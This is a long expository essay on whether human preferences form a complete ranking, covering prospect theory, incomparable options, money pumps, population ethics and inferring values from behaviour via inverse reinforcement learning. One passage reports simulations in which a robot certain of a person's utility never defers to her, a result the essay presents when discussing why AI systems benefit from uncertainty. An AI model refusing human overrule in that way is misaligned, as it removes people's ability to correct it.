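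The bets in these experiments are also almost equally good on average, so small influences can change people's answers. If the long shot offered $1,600 instead of $16, nearly everybody would both choose it and price it higher. The fact that people construct their preferences therefore probably limits how fine a ranking researchers can find, more than it shows that people have no ranking. The limit is more serious where people have little experience of the options, as when an official asks what they would pay to save a species of beetle. They have never bought anything like that, and they have no market in which to correct their answers.

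### Is the difficulty risk or complexity?

Prospect theory and its rivals assume that people's strange valuations of gambles have something to do with risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by removing the risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing, and said what the set was worth to them. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay its contents. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the payment was the average of all the boxes. The mirror for this set therefore paid exactly $22.50, and no attitude to risk could justify valuing it at any other amount.

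The 184 participants in the main experiment valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors, and misvalued both in much the same way. They overvalued gains that came in only a few boxes and undervalued gains that came in most of them, and did the reverse for losses. This pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. The extra weight that people give to losses was about 80 per cent as strong in mirrors, even though nobody who showed it there could lose anything. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to value lotteries further from their average payout, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14 per cent of participants showed the classic pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

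Oprea concludes that much of the evidence for prospect theory reflects mistakes people make when options are hard to evaluate, and that policymakers shouldn't treat it as showing what people want. If so, the people in these experiments already had a ranking, perhaps a preference for more money on average, but failed to act on it.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) object in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* that the experiment confused people. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. The typical participant in the remaining quarter valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of the same amount, compared with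 about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

Confusion can even produce the pattern that prospect theory describes. A 10 per cent chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, so a random answer between $0 and $25 will usually be too high. A 90 per cent chance is worth $22.50, so a random answer will usually be too low. Careless participants would therefore seem to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, and the same people would do so in both mirrors and lotteries.

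In reply, Oprea points out that the correlation between lotteries and mirrors is about as strong among participants who made no errors in training. This is a fair answer to the claim that confusion produced the correlation, but it doesn't explain why the typical member of that group priced the mirrors correctly but not the lotteries. These participants could evidently do the arithmetic, so their lottery valuations look more like a real attitude to risk.

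Simple choices between two options should be a better test than long lists of prices, because random answers to them don't produce the pattern, but the results conflict. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found that people choose between mirrors almost exactly as they choose between lotteries. Data Colada describes a new experiment by George Wu, one of the critics, in which people treated the two very differently.

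The critics seem right that Oprea's experiment can't show that earlier results were mostly mistakes, since its participants were much more confused than those in earlier studies. But Oprea also found, as Slovic would have expected, that switching to another standard way of eliciting prices changed the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. Whoever is right about the mirrors, this makes it hard to treat any one set of prices as a direct measurement of what people want.

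### Letting a machine find the formula

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory by thinking about a few dozen questions. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues tried to find a better formula by collecting choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and training neural networks to predict them. Some networks were tightly restricted and could, for instance, learn only the shape of a utility function. Others could also learn how to weight probabilities, or could score each gamble in any way, as long as they scored it separately. The least restricted networks could use information about both gambles together to predict the choice.

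The least constrained networks predicted best once they had enough data. Any rule that scores each gamble separately produces a transitive ranking, so if predictions improve when a gamble's score can depend on the alternative, people's choices don't quite fit any single ranking of gambles. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that predicted almost as well. It mixes two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles.

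Tobias Thomas and colleagues reported in 2024 that the online participants often came close to choosing at random, even when one gamble was better in every respect. A network trained on a smaller laboratory study predicted the online choices much better once the researchers added this kind of noise to it. The apparent dependence on the rival gamble that the networks learned could therefore be partly carelessness, since people make more mistakes with some pairs than with others.

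Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, covers much more than gambles. They further trained a language model on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with flying carpets.

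Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall strings of 256 digits, where people manage about seven. Others removed the instructions from some of the tasks and found that it often still predicted the answers well, apparently from regularities in the sequence of earlier choices. A model that can predict choices without information about the options can't be representing a preference between them, though this doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict what people will do in experiments like those it was trained on. And since Centaur is trained on whatever people did, it reproduces a student's overpriced long shot as faithfully as her considered choice, without indicating which one she would stand by.

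## What if two options cannot be ranked?

Most of the experiments on choice made people pick one of two options, but people can pick an option without ranking it above the other. Suppose Nadia is good enough to become either a mathematician or a professional cellist. She has spent months thinking about both lives and talking to people who lead them, and she still ranks neither above the other. Completeness requires her to prefer one career or to consider them exactly equally good. If she does neither, no single utility function represents her preferences.

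### No common unit, or no ranking

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes six ideas that philosophers have called incommensurability. She recommends keeping that word for values that no common unit can measure, and calling two options incomparable when no ranking of them holds. "Incommensurability" comes from Greek geometry, where the Pythagoreans found that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, even though the diagonal is longer. Similarly, no unit measures both the fairness of a tax and the pleasure of eating pie, but a voter can still care more about the fairness.

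Chang adds that when one option is better than another, it is always better in some respect. Nadia may be able to rank the two careers by financial security but not by how well her life would go. Even human life doesn't outrank good food in every choice. An emergency room doctor who could work 20 hours a day but works 16 and eats proper dinners hasn't misjudged the value of lives.

Only incomparability conflicts with completeness. If Nadia can rank every pair of options on a finite list, and her rankings are transitive, a utility function can represent her preferences even though no unit measures both mathematical discovery and musical performance. If she can also rank all gambles between careers, and her rankings meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, their theorem gives her a cardinal scale. But that scale would measure her preferences, so it wouldn't show that the values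 themselves share a unit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they aren't equally good, which is closer to what Chang means by "incomparable."

### The small-improvement argument

Perhaps Nadia can't choose because she finds the careers exactly equally good, in which case her preferences are complete after all. We can test this by having the orchestra offer her another £500 a year.

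1. Nadia prefers neither mathematics to music nor music to mathematics.
2. She prefers the better-paid music career to the original one.
3. She doesn't prefer the better-paid music career to mathematics.
4. If mathematics and music were exactly equally good to her, then by transitivity anything she prefers to music she would also prefer to mathematics.

If the original two careers were equally good to her, she would prefer the better-paid music career to mathematics (second and fourth lines). She doesn't (third line), so the original two aren't equally good to her. Since she doesn't prefer either of them to the other, her preferences are incomplete.

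Joseph Raz made the argument well known in 1986 with a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinetist. Duncan Luce had published a version for preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

Nadia notices the extra £500, since she immediately chooses the better-paid of the two music careers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a model in which a person has one utility function but can't tell two options apart when their utilities are too close. This would explain why the extra pay doesn't make her choose music over mathematics, but she would then also be unable to choose between the two music careers.

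### Why can't she rank them?

Raz concluded that some options are incomparable. On his view, neither of Nadia's careers is better, they aren't equally good, and no other comparison holds between them, so she can rationally choose either.

Chang thinks two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation parity, and argues for it by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks a small difference of one kind can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including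 Michelangelo.

Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since taking one grain away never seems to turn a heap into something else. This is a serious problem for the argument, though parity could still exist.

John Broome attributes the whole phenomenon to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. On this view, it is neither true nor false that the better-paid music career is better than mathematics, so the third line of the argument isn't true as it stands. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that we can't use the argument to distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness.

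Broome also argues that vagueness and incomparability can't both exist. He relies on the principle that if it is false that music is better, but not false that mathematics is better, then mathematics is better. Critics have found several apparent counterexamples to this principle. Without the principle, vagueness is still a simple explanation, since everybody already accepts that ordinary words are vague, but it isn't the only possible one.

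Others, such as Donald Regan, think that either one career is better or the two are equal, and Nadia just doesn't know which. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's reply. Suppose someone wants the tastier of a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and has tasted both, so she knows how each tastes to her. She may have no preference between them, and still have none when somebody adds whipped cream to the pie, even though she likes the pie better with cream.

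The reply works less well for careers, because nobody has lived both of Nadia's lives. But it is still hard to explain her preferences by ignorance alone. Suppose she thinks each career is equally likely to be the better one, and by the same amount. The two careers then have the same expected value for her, so adding £500 to one should make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she must lack definite probabilities or definite values, which means that her attitudes are incomplete as well as her knowledge.

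These explanations mostly concern which career is *better*, but completeness is about which one Nadia *prefers*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz connects the two by saying that options are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either. Nadia could then have a complete ranking that puts music first, while a friend with the same talents could reasonably put mathematics first. The argument therefore shows that Nadia's preferences are incomplete only if she really has no preference. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) notes that even then we can describe her preferences as incomplete or as indeterminate.

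### Several utility functions at once

Although no single utility function fits Nadia, a set of them can. We say she prefers one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. Two functions are enough here:

| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 1 |
| Music | 1 | 2 |
| Music with better pay | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The first function scores mathematics above both music careers, and the second scores it below both, so Nadia doesn't rank mathematics against either of them. Both functions score the better-paid music career above the original one, so she prefers it. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A large enough pay rise would still make her prefer music to mathematics. If it added 1.2 on both functions, music would score 2.2 and 3.2, which is higher than mathematics on each.

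In 1962 Robert Aumann proved that, even without assuming completeness, a single function can always give the higher expected utility to whichever gamble is preferred. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. For instance, the average of Nadia's two functions gives mathematics and music 1.5 each and the better-paid music career 1.6. The average never contradicts her preferences, but someone who saw only these numbers could wrongly conclude that she prefers the better-paid music career to mathematics.

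Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a set of functions can describe such preferences exactly. If someone's preferences over gambles are transitive, independent and suitably continuous, there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(B)] \ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U,$$

where $A \succsim B$ means that *A* is at least as good as *B* to her, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. If the set contains just one function, this is ordinary expected utility. Rabinowicz similarly remarks that when no single number can represent the value of something, a list of numbers might.

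The set also affects how Nadia should choose between gambles, as in a puzzle Caspar Hare described in 2010. Suppose she can choose between two contracts that depend on a fair coin toss. The first gives her mathematics on heads and music on tails, plus a bonus worth 0.1 on both functions either way. The second gives her music on heads and mathematics on tails, with no bonus. However the coin lands, she can't rank what she gets from the first contract against what she would have got from the second. But the first has an expected utility of 1.6 on both functions and the second has 1.5, so she should choose the first if the set represents her preferences. Hare agrees, though philosophers still dispute this.

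If Nadia has to choose one career, the functions don't determine which. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for choosing from such a set. The first rejects an option only if another beats it on every function, while the second accepts only options that are best on at least one function. Suppose Nadia could also become a schoolteacher, which scores 1.4 on both functions. The first rule allows teaching, because neither mathematics nor music beats it on both. The second excludes it, which is reasonable because Nadia would prefer a coin toss between mathematics and music, worth 1.5 on both functions, to becoming a teacher.

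The same mathematics fits several explanations of why Nadia can't rank the careers. Each function could be one way of making "better" precise, or one guess about values she doesn't know. But the model conflicts with the principle behind Chang's series of sculptors. If we repeatedly lower the original music career's score by 0.1 on both functions, a single small step eventually changes it from unranked against mathematics to worse than mathematics.

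### The money pump

A money-pump argument tries to show that people who break some condition can end up worse off through their own choices. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the person could have kept for free what she ends up paying for, and that she knew in advance which choices were coming. The argument for completeness can run as follows:

1. Nadia has an offer from the orchestra at the better salary.
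2. A university offers her a post in mathematics in exchange. She prefers neither, so her preferences allow her to accept, and she does.
3. A second orchestra then offers her the original salary in exchange for the university post. She prefers neither of these, so she accepts again.
4. She now has a music career that she likes less than the one she gave up. The first orchestra will take her back for a fee that is smaller than the extra pay is worth to her, so she pays it. She ends up where she began, minus the fee.

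This argument is weaker than the one against cycles of preference, where the person wants to make every swap. Nadia's preferences allow the first two swaps but don't require them. But a critic can still say that rational preferences shouldn't even allow such a loss.

The standard reply is that Nadia can remember what she has turned down and never take an option she likes less than one she has already given up. When the second orchestra makes its offer, she remembers the better-paid job and stays in mathematics. This rule never makes her choose something she likes less than what she has. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions about how an agent behaves, and that a crucial one is probably false. Another forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*,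 raises a similar objection to Gustafsson's argument against cycles.

Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. If so, Nadia should treat the second orchestra's offer as if she had never had the better-paid job. The assumption sounds reasonable, but careers seem to be a counterexample. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that a career usually goes well only if a person sticks with it, so someone who constantly switches misses what makes either career worth choosing. Broome says that in giving up the better-paid music career for mathematics, Nadia has already decided against worse music careers. She can change her mind, but then she has to disown the earlier decision.

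The memory rule doesn't make her preferences complete in practice, because her choice between mathematics and music still depends on what she chose earlier. She now acts as if she prefers mathematics to music. But if she had started with a slightly better-paid post in mathematics and swapped it for music, the same rule would make her refuse to return to mathematics at the original salary, so no single ranking of careers describes what she does. The money pump therefore gives her a reason to make her choices fit together over time, but it doesn't show that she must rank every pair of options.

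### Letting people decline to choose

Ordinary choice experiments can't reveal a missing preference, because everyone has to choose something. In 2006 Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let participants postpone a choice for a small cost. Someone who finds two options exactly equal has no reason to pay for a delay. Enough participants paid for the researchers to conclude that the participants' preferences were significantly incomplete. Some may have expected to discover their preference by thinking longer, which would fit the view that people don't know their own rankings.

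Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti reported in 2022 that when people were allowed to say they could not rank two gambles, about 40 per cent did so at least once, though not often. The same people were less consistent when they had to choose. In another study that year, Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues offered participants real goods, and those who could pay a little to postpone choosing made more consistent choices than those who could not.

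These results suggest that gaps in people's preferences are real but fairly rare for simple options. They also suggest that some of the inconsistency in earlier experiments came from making people choose. None of the studies involved options as different as Nadia's careers, where gaps may be more common.

Benavoli and colleagues raise the same problem for the data that developers use to train language models, which usually come from people who must choose the better of two answers. Someone who can't rank the answers may choose differently on different days, and a program that fits a single utility function to her choices will treat this as error. If Nadia had to choose repeatedly between music and mathematics, she might choose each half the time, and the usual formula for noisy choices would then give them equal utilities. If she chose the better-paid music career over the original music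 career 98 per cent of the time, the formula would predict that she would also choose it over mathematics 98 per cent of the time, but she might do so only about half the time.

This could affect whether a machine lets people overrule it. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues use, a robot gains nothing by letting a person decide if it is certain what she wants and thinks she makes random mistakes. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility function never deferred to her. But each simulated person had a single utility function, and no real people took part. The argument shows convincingly that forced choices can hide incomparability, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

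### Populations that no ranking can fit

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making important decisions about human lives shouldn't use an exact ranking of outcomes. The argument starts from theorems in population ethics, which compares groups of different people and different sizes. One of them, by Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four principles that many people find plausible:

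1. Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Let P be such a population, with a million people at a welfare level of 100.
2. Making everyone in a population better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make it worse. So we can raise the million to 101 and add a huge number of people at level 1. The result, Q, is at least as good as P.
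3. If enough people are badly off, giving everyone the same low level of welfare, slightly above theirs, is at least as good as leaving a few people very well off. So if Q adds enough people, R, in which everyone in Q is at level 2, is at least as good as Q.
4. If two populations are the same size and everyone is equally well off within each, the one with higher welfare is better. So S, in which the same number of people are at level 3, is better than R.

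By transitivity, S is better than P. But life at level 3 is still barely worth living, so by the first principle P is at least as good as S. No complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four principles.

Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open. Leaving open only the comparison between P and S doesn't work, because the other three principles already make S better than P, so at least two of the four comparisons have to stay open.

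The alternative is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so their probabilities of being broken must add up to at least 1, and at least one principle has a probability of 25 per cent or more. In general, when *n* principles form such a cycle, at least one has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken. A system could then act when one option is sufficiently likely to be best, and ask a person when none is.

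A utilitarian who rejects the first principle can still rank all populations by adding up everyone's welfare. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build one such answer into a powerful system while people disagree so deeply. That is a good reason for caution, but it is mainly about moral uncertainty. Eckersley allows that the probabilities could represent uncertainty about a single correct ranking, in which case any two populations could be compared.

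Leaving options unranked also works less well for populations than for careers. Derek Parfit hoped to block arguments like this one by saying that two of the populations are only imprecisely equal. But then the larger population must never become better than the other, however many people we add to it, whereas a big enough pay rise would persuade Nadia to choose music. Chang accepts that this kind of parity is generally implausible, but thinks it may hold for populations.

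### Who settles the priorities?

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. The argument is based on value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that don't reduce to one. Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, justice and mercy conflict, and that some of these conflicts can't be resolved without losing something important.

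Having several separate values doesn't imply that some options can't be ranked. Justice and mercy may have no common unit, yet a judge may still be able to rank every sentence she could pass. James Griffin argued that when a choice means losing something irreplaceable, people may mistake the loss for a sign that the options can't be ranked. But options can be ranked even when choosing between them involves a real loss, since someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. Pluralism makes gaps in a ranking more likely, but showing that a particular gap exists still requires something like the small-improvement argument.

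Spizzirri's stronger objection is that partial rankings and sets of objectives only postpone the problem, because a system must eventually do one thing. To choose among options that no other option beats on every objective, it has to weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time. For example, a post on an online forum may have value as free expression but pose a risk to other users, and a partial ranking may allow a moderator either to remove it or to leave it up.

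An arbitrary choice can be justified. Amartya Sen held that a choice is justified if no available alternative is better, even when the chosen option isn't at least as good as all the others. Nadia can toss a coin and become a mathematician without deciding how much music is worth. Her partial ranking still rules out the original music career when the better-paid one is available. The forum case is harder because people expect moderators to treat similar posts alike, and tossing a coin for each post wouldn't do that. Somebody has to set a policy, and Spizzirri is right that the partial ranking doesn't determine which one.

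Goodman concludes more broadly from parity that people don't have anything like a reward function. This is right if it means that a single number can't always represent what someone wants, but two functions were enough to represent Nadia's preferences exactly. Like Chang, Goodman also thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one of them by committing herself to it, and that machines shouldn't make such choices for people. A machine could toss the coin for Nadia. Whether it matters that she chooses her career herself is a separate question, because the two functions score only the careers, not how she came to have one.

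## Can a person's values be worked out from behaviour?

Nadia has no complete ranking of careers for anyone to discover. But most people can rank simpler options, and an observer might hope to recover the ranking from their choices. Suppose Maya can walk to work through a park, along a canal or down a high street, and usually takes the park. To conclude that she likes the park best, the observer has to assume that she is fairly good at getting what she wants, and watching her walk can't confirm that.

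### From choices to scores

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy, without making claims about their minds. If a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money, she reveals that she prefers apples, and choosing pears in the same situation later would be inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists who gave up cardinal utility in the 1930s still thought of preferences as mental evaluations, not as a way to rationalise behaviour after the fact. The difference matters when people fail to do what they intend. If Maya oversleeps and misses a train, a strict reading of her behaviour implies that she preferred to miss it.

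People also choose differently on different days. Suppose roadworks often close one of Maya's three routes. When the high street is closed, she takes the park over the canal on 75 per cent of mornings, and when the park is closed, she takes the canal over the high street on 80 per cent. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each option *i* has a hidden strength *p*ᵢ, and the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

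$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

where the score *r* is the natural logarithm of the strength. If the high street has a strength of 1, the canal must have 4, since 4/5 is 80 per cent, and the park must have 12, since 12/16 is 75 per cent. The formula then predicts that Maya will take the park over the high street on 12 mornings out of 13, or about 92 per cent. Multiplying all the strengths by the same number changes none of these predictions, so only the differences between scores mean anything.

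The formula doesn't explain why Maya takes the canal one morning in four, and her choices fit three accounts equally well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and computer scientists reached the same probabilities from different assumptions. Economists suppose that what is best for Maya changes with passing influences that she knows about and the observer doesn't, so she never makes a mistake. Computer scientists give an agent an extra reward for varying its behaviour. Many researchers instead treat the canal mornings as random errors.

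### From routes to rewards

A person may put up with one part of a walk for the sake of a later part. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that makes such a sequence of acts sensible. It is useful when nobody can write the reward function down, for example for a robot that has to scramble an egg. A reward function can also apply to situations that a record of behaviour doesn't cover. If Maya moves house, her old walking route is no use, but knowing how much she cares about trees and traffic would help in choosing a new one.

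In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters. It captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists use similar methods to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had very high taxes on new cars, so there was little past variation to help predict the effect of lower taxes. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates.

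Even if Maya never makes a mistake, her behaviour fits more than one reward function. Suppose she gets 1 for walking to the park and 2 for walking from there to the office, while the two halves of the high street route are worth 1 and 0. The park wins by 3 to 1. Now subtract 10 from the step into the park and add 10 to the step out of it. These steps are worth −9 and 12, which still add up to 3, so she still takes the park. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result, which Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established in 2002. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, the reward function

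$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

produces the same behaviour as *r*. Here *s* is the current situation, *a* the act, *s*′ the next situation and γ the factor that discounts later rewards. In Maya's case Φ is 10 for the park and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1.

Seeing Maya in other circumstances can remove this ambiguity. Suppose that on a Saturday she can either walk to the park and sit there or stay at home, and that neither sitting nor staying at home earns any reward. She goes under the original rewards, since 1 is more than 0, and stays at home under the altered ones. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that watching someone choose perfectly in enough different environments leaves only the zero and the unit of the reward scale undetermined, and this remaining ambiguity is harmless.

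### Competent, perverse or indifferent

Real people don't choose perfectly, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how well someone chooses. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into acts and includes all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*), which is what the person does in each situation. Several readings of Maya give the same policy:

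| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses | If the council closes the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | The park most | Picks what she wants most | She is worse off |
| Perverse | The park least | Picks what she wants least | She is better off |
| Habitual | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | It makes no difference to her |

The perverse reading fits Maya's behaviour because its two reversals cancel out. Suppose a planner *p* with rewards *R* produces her behaviour. A second planner, which treats every reward as *p* would treat its negative, produces the same behaviour when given the rewards −*R*. More generally, any reward function fits her behaviour if we choose a suitable planner.

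The formula for noisy comparisons has the same problem. Researchers often multiply the difference in scores by a number β, which measures how reliably someone's choices follow her scores. If we reverse the signs of β and of all Maya's scores, every predicted probability stays the same. Researchers rule this out by assuming that β is positive, which means assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that standard methods also use a single β for everything, which treats departures from a person's preferences as uniform noise rather than systematic bias.

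A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its rewards, and argue as follows:

1. Any description of Maya's planner and rewards that fits her behaviour lets us compute her policy with almost no extra code. So her policy is hardly more complex than the simplest such description.
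2. A few more lines turn the policy into a habitual reading, in which she ignores all rewards and follows the policy. So this reading is about as simple as any reading can be.
3. A few lines also turn any sensible reading into its perverse counterpart, by reversing both the planner and the rewards. So the two are about equally simple.

This depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible reading has the shortest code. But choosing a language for that reason would assume the answer.

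Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible reading is more complex than the habitual one, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if this conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reading from its perverse counterpart. Evolution can't either, because a competent Maya and a perverse one behave alike and so would leave equally many descendants.

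### Why watching for longer doesn't help

Seeing Maya on a Saturday helped because the two reward functions predicted different behaviour, but the competent, perverse and habitual readings always predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. Asking Maya what she likes doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. A perverse Maya would say that she loves the park, and so would one who says it out of habit.

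Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Rather than give up, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her call is therefore consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this situation, depending on what she believes about Bob's hand.

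We could probably find out by watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but that assumes she will pursue her goal competently once she has the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such assumptions all the time, often the same ones, and conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone.

### Reading beliefs and desires together

Philosophers had made a similar point decades earlier. Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) each wrote a paper called "Radical Interpretation" about how someone could work out what a stranger means and thinks. Davidson emphasised that beliefs and desires explain acts only in combination. Maya's walk through the park may show that she likes trees, or that she dislikes them but believes the park is the quickest way to work. We could infer her desires from what she does if we knew her beliefs,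 or her beliefs if we knew her desires. Since we know neither, we have to attribute both at once and assume that her acts make sense in the light of them.

Davidson and Lewis both relied on a principle of charity. Davidson thought we must interpret a stranger as mostly consistent and mostly right by our own standards, because if we found her wrong about nearly everything, we would lose our reason to think we had identified her beliefs. Lewis asked interpreters to attribute the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with the stranger's history. In 1983 he added that an interpretation must do more than fit the stranger's behaviour, since bizarre combinations of belief and desire can fit it perfectly.

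Charity rules out the perverse Maya, since nobody with an ordinary life would work out what she wants and then reliably do the opposite. Davidson and Armstrong would probably disagree about what this achieves. Davidson thought charity was part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, which would mean the perverse reading was never a real possibility. If charity is only an assumption that people happen to share, a perverse Maya is conceivable, and we could be wrong to rule her out. In practice, an observer has to make the same assumption either way.

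Charity is harder to justify for minds less like ours. Researchers who treat a hermit crab's departure from its shell as a sign of its preferences assume that crabs are fairly good at getting what they want. This is plausible when the crab is escaping an electric shock. But if a mind has an unfamiliar history, a human interpreter might not know which desires would be reasonable or which mistakes to expect. She could then find human values in it mainly because she had assumed them.

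### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Since observers need assumptions, researchers have tried to state them openly and work out how much each one helps. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. Suppose Maya always takes the park and her colleague Leo always takes the canal. Suppose also that they want the same things from a walk and neither ever chooses a route more than 1 point worse than the best. Then the high street can't be more than 1 point better than either of their routes, and the park and the canal can't differ by more than 1 point. If the park is really 3 points better than the high street, the limit also rules out the reversed rewards, under which the park would be 3 points worse.

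Each additional person can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that enough suitably different people can narrow it nearly as far as one person who never made a mistake, even if none of them is close to mistake-free. But a reward function that scores every route the same always remains in the set, because under it no choice is a mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule that favours reward functions that distinguish what people did from what they might have done. The limits must also come from a source other than the behaviour, and the method assumes that everyone wants the same things, which is often false.

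Even a person's mistakes can help an observer work out her values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning what to do. If he assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, he can find out which act she prefers in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If her errors instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with worse errors being rarer, he can also estimate her rewards. He could then use how often Maya spends her morning by the canal to estimate how close it comes to the park in her preferences. But this assumption is demanding, because someone whose errors follow the formula exactly must know exactly how good each option is.

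Systematic bias is harder to deal with than random error. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who misperceive how well things turn out. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 40 per cent of the time, and a diner remembers half of his bad meals there as good. He then remembers 70 per cent of his meals there as good (the 40 per cent that were, plus half of the other 60). If the same distortion affects every restaurant, he will choose exactly as an accurate diner would in a town where the restaurants really are as good as he remembers. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only where the diner eats can do no better than guess whether he is the biased diner or the accurate one, however long she watches.

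She may be able to find out by intervening if the diner has confirmation bias, which makes people discount evidence against what they already believe. Suppose he is already confident that a restaurant is good, and the observer arranges a long run of bad meals there. An unbiased diner will eventually go elsewhere, but a sufficiently biased one will explain the bad meals away and return. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of bad meals is enough to tell the two apart with any desired accuracy. The test requires the observer to know roughly what form the bias takes and to give the diner several bad meals. It is not yet known whether watching alone could reveal this kind of bias. The test can also identify the diner's errors only because it assumes that he wants good meals.

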